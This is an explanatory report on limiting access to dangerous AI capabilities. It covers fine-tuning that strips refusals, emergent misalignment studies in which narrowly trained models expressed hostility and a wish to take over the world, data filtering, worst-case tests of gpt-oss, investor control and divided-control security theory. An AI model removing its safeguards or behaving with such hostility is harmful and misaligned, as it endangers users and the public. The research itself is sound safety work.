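If only some training examples weaken the safeguards, a vendor could remove them. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far each one pushes the model's internal activity towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples were at least as safe as before fine-tuning. This is promising for vendors who know about the problem, but some may find that the risky examples are the ones that teach the skill they need.

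People can also remove the refusals deliberately, which is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm. They suggest that causation is hard to prove and that news reports rarely say whether anyone had modified the model. So the experiments show that honest vendors can weaken safeguards, but nobody knows how often weakened safeguards have helped someone do damage.

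### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described what they called emergent misalignment, which is a different fault from no longer refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming examples whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world.

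*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open-weight programming model from Alibaba. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material. The flaws in the code therefore can't explain the effect alone, because they didn't produce it in a setting where they were appropriate.

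The headline figure of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that the researchers chose after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each open-weight model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had it complete 240 sentences that didn't invite a harmful answer. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one, which separates the effect of insecure code from the general damage any fine-tuning can do.

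GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two of the 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, showed it in both runs. Both are very large, and DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights. Three others showed it in one run. DeepSeek's score fell by 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other, while Qwen's fell by only about one point each time.

The training data seems to matter as much as the model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which training on insecure code did not cause misalignment in Qwen3-32B, a smaller Alibaba model, but training on medical data did, at a rate of about 42%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, and the model's misalignment rate rose from zero to 40.7%. A vendor therefore can't rely on a low rate with one dataset if it plans to use another.

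Other researchers doubt how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training, but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the data. A few good examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost at once. When the researchers evened out those features without changing the examples' meaning, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. Measured rates also change when a different judge scores the same answers, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, and the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

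Emergent misalignment matters less directly for access controls than the loss of refusals, because a model that insults or deceives its user hasn't given an outsider a dangerous capability. But the experiments show that a vendor can train a model on one subject and change its behaviour in another that the vendor had no reason to test. This could happen by accident if the vendor's old code or archived advice were full of errors, although few companies would have a dataset as consistently bad as the experimental ones.

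Schreiber and Goldstein found that the open-weight models usually learned the task before the misalignment appeared. Stopping training early prevented the misalignment in all seven affected runs and kept an average of 93% of the skill being taught. To do this, a vendor has to save copies of the model during training and test each one, which is easy with open weights. The researchers couldn't get such copies of GPT-4o, so they trained it with much smaller weight changes, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Hosted fine-tuning keeps the developer's controls in place, but it can leave an honest vendor with fewer ways to check its own work.

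A vendor can also test its model and miss the fault. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three countermeasures that developers use in production. All three reduced misalignment, but some of the remaining misalignment appeared only when the prompt contained certain contexts. Some of these contexts were harmless, so a standard test might not include them.

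### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals are fragile because the hazardous knowledge is still in the model. Researchers have tried to remove it after training, which is called unlearning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that these techniques hide hazardous knowledge more than they remove it. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back, so a vendor could restore it without meaning to, soon after it gets the model.

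Developers can instead keep the knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. In the stricter version of the filter, they discarded any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

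The test of the models' knowledge used questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for weapons-related biology. Without a list of possible answers to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained resistant, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the advantage of filtering at more than tenfold.

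The most useful result may be the one that applies to honest vendors. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not change the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The same harmless training quickly disabled circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant passage, as it would if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the passage. They note that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. The remaining danger is a user who can find the material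 but needs help to understand and apply it.

The cost of computing is unlikely to stop an attacker. The longest attacks in the study took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Filtering helps mainly because the attacker needs a large amount of suitable text and enough expertise to choose it.

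Facts about pathogens are also easier to filter out than skills in computer intrusion. A model without detailed virology is still useful to most customers. But finding flaws in software depends on understanding software, which is one of the main things customers pay for, so a developer could hardly filter out intrusion skills without harming that understanding.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and studied how dangerous the model could then become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's training methods to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as they could in biology and computer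 intrusion.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, the training improved gpt-oss considerably, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it learned to use a web browser better. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and scored lower on the rest. On a set of outside tests, the two models scored about the same.

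The extra training made little difference in computer intrusion. The researchers used 264 practice challenges, but the model still made general mistakes such as mismanaging its time and giving up on promising approaches. Neither the model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model had not reached High in either field.

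The researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals and kept its abilities, so this test doesn't show that its safeguards would last. OpenAI judged the release acceptable because the underlying model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, and because other open-weight models were already nearly as good in biology. That argument stops holding as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could together reach a dangerous level.

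The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model, even though OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, which it hadn't done for o4-mini. A model can presumably learn most of a subject from half the texts about it, so this result doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly everything on the dangerous topics.

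As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems* had identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published tests of hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Attempts to improve on filtering in 2026

Two later projects try to make filtering more precise or more durable, and both use medical knowledge as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a model can learn unwanted knowledge from a few sentences in an otherwise harmless document, and discarding the whole document loses the useful text around them. The researchers chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

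Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and suppress the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Between ordinary training steps on filtered data, they add steps that raise the loss on medical text, so the model gets worse at predicting it. In a model with one billion weights, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. That is a large gain, but the model is far smaller than the ones that worry governments, and a determined attacker with enough text could still restore the knowledge.

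Filtering may also protect specialised biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. Nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Virus genomes are also compact and in a standard format, so an attacker might find them easier to collect than a good library of laboratory know-how.

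All these methods work only if the developer uses them before release. A single developer that releases a strong open-weight model without the filtering can undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, because a user needs only one unfiltered model.

### How long a restriction on a closed model lasts

The same is true of access controls on closed models, which lose most of their force once people can download something comparable.

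O'Brien and colleagues, relying on sources from 2024, wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months. More recent estimates are shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap may have narrowed, or the estimates may differ because they use different tests.

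How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on tests is an imperfect guide to their danger. An open-weight model can match a closed one on short exercises and still be less reliable in a long attack on a real network. But its user can fine-tune it for such an attack, and its published score usually comes from tests run before that fine-tuning.

If the institute's range applied to Mythos Preview, which the first organisations received on 7 April 2026, open-weight models would have caught up between early August and early November. Anthropic opened its three-tier scheme to applications in October, when six months had passed. The launch partners may have had a useful head start, but a smaller company that applied in the autumn could have received access at about the time attackers could get the same capabilities from open-weight models.

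## What control do investors, lenders and owners hold?

Investors, lenders and owners usually have no part in handling customers' requests, so they can affect access only by influencing a company that does.

Some financiers also control access in another way. Amazon, for example, owns shares in Anthropic, but it can drop a Bedrock customer because it runs Bedrock, not because it owns shares.

### The levers

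Shares usually carry the right to vote for the board of directors. An investor with a board seat votes on major decisions, while one with only a board observer can listen. Investors may also negotiate a veto over specific decisions. A veto lets an investor block a release but not force one, so an investor that wants a restricted model sold more widely needs a majority or allies.

Information rights entitle an investor to accounts, plans or risk reports that the public doesn't see. An investor has to know something about a developer's safeguards to object when they weaken.

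Rights to the technology give an investor more control. An investor with a licence to run the model independently can choose its own customers and safeguards, unless the licence forbids this. The developer's access controls then apply only to the developer's own sales.

Exclusive hosting means that only one cloud company may sell the model. A customer it turns away can't try another cloud, as they could if three companies sold it.

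A lender can secure a loan on computers, which lets it seize them if the borrower stops paying. It would get the machines but no right to the model that ran on them. But a borrower that could lose its data centre has a strong reason to keep sales up.

An investor can also refuse to join the next funding round. This threat matters more the sooner the company needs the money.

### Documented terms in 2025 and 2026

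In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and the FTC pointed out that all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models.

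According to the FTC's announcement, the cloud companies kept rights to equity and a share of revenue in return for their money, and gained certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025) quotes the report as saying that they held these rights "to varying degrees". The staff were studying competition, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their findings establish that financiers had a formal say in these companies, but the staff were not looking for disputes over the release of a dangerous capability.

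Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, contains more recent terms. Companies file this form with US regulators before selling shares to the public.

Amazon and Google have almost no formal votes in Anthropic. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. A single Class F share, held by a company whose members are the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public buyers of ordinary shares can't outvote the founders on those matters.

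The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The investors' money comes with conditions. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a milestone in computing capacity. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The chip company Broadcom's notes, a form of loan, cover Anthropic's chip rent, and the 9% interest accumulates instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole $42 billion at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $65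 billion after five years.

Anthropic also relies on its backers to reach customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its pricing and commercial terms and might favour their own models. If one of them stopped selling Claude, it would do more immediate damage than a shareholder without a vote could. However, it would also lose its fees, and the other two would still sell the model.

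### Ownership as an access test

A company's ownership can also determine whether it may become a customer. Anthropic's September 2025 rule bars companies that are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, from unsupported regions.

The ownership test closes a gap in the region rules. Previously, a Chinese company could open a subsidiary in Singapore that would pass a check of its own address. Anthropic now checks the parent company as well.

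Layers of ownership make this harder. Suppose a parent company from an unsupported region owns 60% of an investment fund in Singapore, and the fund owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the two shares gives the parent 36% of the firm, which is under the limit. But the parent controls the fund and the fund controls the firm, so the parent can probably decide what the firm does with Claude. To spot this, Anthropic has to know who owns the fund, and many countries don't publish that information.

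Minority shareholders can together hold a majority. If three companies own 20% each, a reviewer who finds only one of them will see a small shareholder. An investor with 30% and a veto, or a lender the firm can't do without, may also have influence while falling below any majority threshold.

A large stake in Anthropic does not necessarily bring voting control. Bloomberg calculated that Amazon's economic stake was about 9% in October. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that, under the amended filing of 17 November, Amazon would own 14.7% after the share offering, or 23.8% if it converted all its notes (loans that can turn into shares). NDTV Profit had reported a cap of 12%, so the documents may count shares in more than one way. Amazon has no ordinary vote at any of these percentages, while the founders' single share carries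 a majority of the votes. Anthropic would find no majority owner if it applied its 50% test to itself.

The rule also depends on customers giving their real names. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba were active more than six months after it introduced the rule, and people who buy from a relay are never asked about ownership. The rule is more useful against large companies that want a contract and can't easily hide who they are.

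### When an intermediary changes hands

An intermediary can pass every check and then change owners. This happened to Cursor, a coding application that offers models from several developers.

In April 2026 Cursor agreed a partnership with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI company xAI in February. The agreement gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX exercised the option in June and completed the purchase on 14 August.

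OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also said it would not give Cursor any future models, and mentioned its responsibility for how customers used the forthcoming Astra.

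OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision made model access a competitive tool and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. The two motives are hard to separate because an owner that trains competing models also has the most to gain from misusing the outputs.

Anthropic responded to the same change of owner by calling Cursor a trusted partner and promising more computing capacity for Claude inside it. Between May and October, Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That gave Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, but there is no evidence that the spending agreement influenced its decision about Cursor.

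Even after OpenAI's cutoff, customers could have used its models through their own OpenAI accounts inside Cursor, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI would have found it easier to identify customers who used their own accounts, but their requests and the answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic.

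OpenAI extended Cursor's access at the deadline instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections for its models and their outputs.

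Neither OpenAI nor SpaceX disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* says nobody can tell what would prevent another dispute. It also relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue before its own share offering or that SpaceX hoped to sell computing power to OpenAI. Neither guess has been confirmed.

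OpenAI gave a company it distrusted access to a stronger model than the one it had threatened to remove. If the new protections work, OpenAI used the threat of cancellation to win terms that the old contract lacked, but outsiders can't judge whether they work without seeing the agreement.

The clause also took effect late. SpaceX and Cursor had already spent months training a model together when they announced the purchase in June, according to Fortune (2026). There is no evidence that they used OpenAI's outputs for this. But if the danger was that a competitor would get those outputs, it existed well before the purchase on 14 August, and checking who owned Cursor would not have revealed it.

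### Rights and their use

The table sets the terms described above beside what is known of their use to change who gets a model.

| Lever | Documented right or term | Known use to change access |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic; Amazon has no board seat or observer | None; they have no ordinary votes to use |
| Conditions on funding | Google can set revenue targets; Amazon's payments depend on computing milestones | No case in the accounts of Anthropic's filing |
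| Information | Cloud partners can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms | No case in the accounts of Anthropic's filing |
| Distribution | Three cloud companies bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue | Cloud companies apply access rules as hosts, not as investors |
| Cancellation after a change of owner | OpenAI could end its contract with Cursor | OpenAI gave notice, extended access, then signed a new agreement |

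The blanks in the third column are weak evidence that financiers stayed out of these decisions. An investor can make a request by phone, and loan agreements are often confidential. A prospectus describes a company's obligations and risks, so it wouldn't normally mention that an investor had asked for fewer restrictions and been refused.

### Do financiers press for wider sale?

Financial pressure could plausibly loosen access controls without anyone asking for it. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026. That is more than half of its third-quarter revenue, which was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Anthropic must also spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. These costs don't fall when a safeguard prevents a sale, so each lost sale leaves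 Anthropic with less money to cover them.

Some safeguards seem to reduce sales. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention, unpopular models and competition from Astra among the reasons Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter. If Google's funding depends on Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic has one more reason to drop a rule that customers dislike, even if Google has no opinion about the rule.

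But Anthropic can earn money from ordinary office and programming work on Fable without unlocking exploit writing, so pressure for revenue isn't necessarily pressure to sell that capability to strangers. Financial pressure would more likely affect the controls that inconvenience many honest customers, such as 30-day retention and the wide safety margin around the classifiers. Anthropic has kept the retention rule so far, and the fall in blocked requests with Fable 5.2 is equally consistent with financial pressure and with better classifiers.

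A threat by investors to withhold the next funding round also looks weak for now. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But he puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more, so investors may have greater leverage later.

Competition could produce the same behaviour without any investor. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's IPO filing as a statement that the company won't slow down alone. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He identifies a conflict of interest but doesn't show that an investor has changed an access rule. Showing that would require a case in which a developer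 wanted to keep a restriction but loosened it after a financier objected.

### Can financiers enforce restraint?

Financiers could also use their money to keep capabilities restricted. Their due diligence before committing money could include an independent test of a developer's safeguards, and the contract could make later payments depend on the developer passing the test again.

The conditions reported from Anthropic's filing instead reward revenue and computing capacity, so an investor who wants restraint would have to seek it by other means. Amazon and Google can't secure it by voting, because the share structure prevents them from either forcing or blocking a release.

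Public investors at least get information about the risks. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing describes them, including the use of its models for cyberattacks and weapons. Investors can use this information to decide what the shares are worth, but disclosing the risks doesn't oblige the company to reduce them.

Insurers often require precautions before they cover a risk, but they can't set such conditions for risks they don't cover. Anthropic warned that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

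The clearest case of a financier's actions leading to tighter access is the June 2026 export-control order, which followed a report by Amazon researchers about Fable 5. They found a weak safeguard by testing the model, which a skilled customer without shares could also have done. The case shows that a financier with technical staff can expose such a weakness, but it is little evidence of the power of investment terms.

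An investor could follow OpenAI's approach to Cursor and suspend funding when a safeguard fails or a dangerous new owner appears. But this would be costly, because any penalty that seriously hurt the company would also reduce the value of the investor's shares. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, for example, were together worth $260 billion to $290 billion at the price range in November's filing.

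## What does security studies predict when control is divided?

Each cloud company, contractor or financier that joins an AI supply chain becomes another party sharing control over the model. Security scholars have long disagreed about whether adding a party makes a dangerous capability safer. Much of the disagreement arises because they had different arrangements in mind. In some, one careless party is enough to release the capability, while in others every party has to fail first.

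### Parallel and series in numbers

Suppose several organisations each hold a secret, and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. Suppose also that the leaks are independent, meaning that a leak at one organisation makes a leak at another no more or less likely. This is control in parallel, where the secret stays safe only if all n holders keep it, so

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

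If p is 2%, the chance is 2% with one holder, 55% with 40 and 98% with 200. About 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos models in April 2026, and about 200 had access in June. But the 2% is invented, like the other probabilities in these examples, so the 98% isn't a forecast.

An average leak rate can also mislead. Suppose 39 of the 40 holders each have a 0.5% chance of leaking and the last has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak is then 34%. Removing that last holder would cut it to 18%, while eliminating the risk from all the other 39 would cut it only to 20%.

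Control in series works the other way, because a thief has to get past every barrier. Suppose there are three barriers and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance of an event that defeats all three at once, such as a bribe to an administrator who can switch them all off. The thief's chance of success is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%, which is about seven times as high. A fourth barrier of the same kind would lower it only to 5.2%, and no number of further barriers could bring it below 5%.

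When holders are in parallel, shared causes instead lower the chance that at least one of them leaks. If the 40 holders always leaked together or not at all, that chance would fall from 55% back to 2%.

Real systems mix the two arrangements. If 40 holders each keep the secret behind three such barriers, and all the failures are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 27%. That chance rises to 91% if each holder also has its own 5% chance of losing all three barriers at once.

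These formulas give only the chance of a first leak. The damage depends on how easily people can copy what leaked, so a leaked weapon design is worse than a leaked password, which the owner can change.

### Why honest holders can still fail

Economists drew a similar distinction by asking how people's separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, questioned the usual assumption that the amount of a public good (something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it) is the sum of what people contribute. The amount equals the smallest contribution under his weakest-link rule and the largest under his best-shot rule.

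Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how high a dike to build on his own land. The sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest. If three citizens build dikes of four, three and one metres, the island has one metre of protection. A secret with many holders is much like Anarchia, since a thief can go to the holder who protects it least. Barriers that a thief must pass one after another are closer to the best-shot rule, because one barrier that nobody can pass is enough.

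Under the weakest-link rule, a citizen of Anarchia can't leave the work to his neighbours, because their dikes don't protect his stretch of coast. Under the best-shot rule, everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with participants who contributed in turn. As the theory predicted, participants free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

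This is mildly encouraging for control in parallel, because it suggests that holders will try to match each other's precautions. But they may match at a low level, since a citizen gains nothing by building a dike higher than the lowest one. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied the case where people know only their own costs. They found several possible equilibria, outcomes in which no one would gain by changing only their own choice, and even the best was inefficient.

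The argument also assumes that everyone who shares control would be harmed if the controls failed. A party that would lose nothing has no reason to maintain them, and if it can make money by selling access to the dangerous capabilities, it has a reason to remove them.

Parallel control can go wrong even when every holder cares about the common good and does its share. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the step's value and acts if the estimate is positive. Because the estimates contain random errors, a larger group is more likely to include someone who wrongly judges a harmful step to be worthwhile. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse.

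In their example, the step has a true value of −1, and errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person makes the wrong decision about 16% of the time. By the same formula as before, a group of four takes the harmful step about 50% of the time and a group of five about 58%. This happens even if the members are unbiased on average, because the most optimistic member decides whether the group acts.

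The curse also works in reverse, when any one member can veto a step. If five members each have a veto and the step has a true value of +1, the group will wrongly block it about 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the permanent members' vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example, though some of those vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest errors. A control that requires every party's approval is therefore likely to refuse too much. For a dual-use tool, this denies access to defenders who could have used it safely.

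A member who understands the problem can correct for it by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, two members should each act only if their estimate of the step's value is above 0.54, and four members only if it is above 1. Members need to know roughly how many others could act, but they won't count outsiders who have quietly obtained the capability.

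Groups can also vote or let one person decide. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) reports that even an arbitrary rule, under which only the tallest member may decide, greatly reduced losses in a simulated group of five. The rule works because it replaces five chances of error with one.

The size of the curse depends on how independent the errors are. Five people who read the same misleading report will make much the same mistake, so they behave more like one person, and consulting each other won't help much.

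Some history counts against the argument. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, and that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset excessive deference to authority. Neither answer settles what the historical record shows. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply published on an online forum, builds on their concession. But a wrong astronomical theory could be corrected later, so Galileo's case is a poor guide to releases that nobody can reverse. The case of the Australian grazier who imported a couple of dozen rabbits in 1859 is a better guide, because their spread could not be reversed.

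### Do more guards mean more security?

After the September 2001 attacks, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons why redundancy, which means having spare components in case others fail, can backfire.

Sagan described common-mode error, in which one fault makes all the components fail together. An aircraft with several engines can fly if one stops, but in July 1989 an engine on a DC-10 exploded and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, so the crew lost the normal flight controls. Guards pose a similar risk, because each one protects the site but also knows its defences and could betray it. Sagan also described social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to act, and overcompensation,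 in which people who feel well protected take more risks.

How much these effects matter depends on their size. Bunn (2004) showed this in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* by changing Sagan's assumption about shirking. Sagan started with one guard who stops an attack 75% of the time, and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming their successes are independent.

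| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A sixth guard makes the force useless under Sagan's assumption, but six guards are much better than one under either of the others. Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, but he stresses that nobody had published data on the real effects. He proposes collecting data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already run, with equipment like that used in laser tag.

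Bunn also describes cases where extra people help. Guards who expect to lose may run away, so those in a larger force may be more willing to fight. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, but one among 20 may not change the result. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, which requires two people to take part in any critical task, so a traitor needs an accomplice. Adding people therefore has opposite effects depending on whether each new person can act alone or can only refuse.

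Hiring in a hurry can undo these gains. Bunn reports some evidence from interviews that after regulators ordered tighter security, guards at some US plants worked longer hours, and employers rushed background checks and held down pay.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's mechanisms at a site whose managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. The managers' ability to supervise did not grow with the force, so infiltration became easier as they hired. Security rose at first, then fell before reaching the target, and the managers responded by hiring still more guards. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a collapse by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to common-mode errors.

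Ghaffarzadegan's simulation shows what would follow if infiltration grew in this way, but not whether it does at real sites. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argued that an earlier article in the same journal, which Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's, had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman separates two kinds of related failure. In the first, one component's failure causes another's, as on the DC-10. In the second, something external disables several components at once, as a flood might. Moving components further apart may prevent the first kind but does little against a flood that covers the whole site.

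### Competing suppliers and private paymasters

A dangerous capability can spread because its holders choose to sell it, as well as through leaks and break-ins. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that competition among sellers helps explain the number of countries that get nuclear weapons. A buyer with several possible suppliers can play them off against each other to get a lower price, better equipment and looser conditions on its use. A supplier that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

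Suppliers can stop this by forming a cartel, a group that agrees on what its members may sell and on what terms. In Gheorghe's account, any member can block a sale. The cartel therefore puts its members in series, whereas competing suppliers are in parallel because a buyer needs only one willing seller. Suppliers outside the cartel remain in parallel with it, so it works only if few of them are capable.

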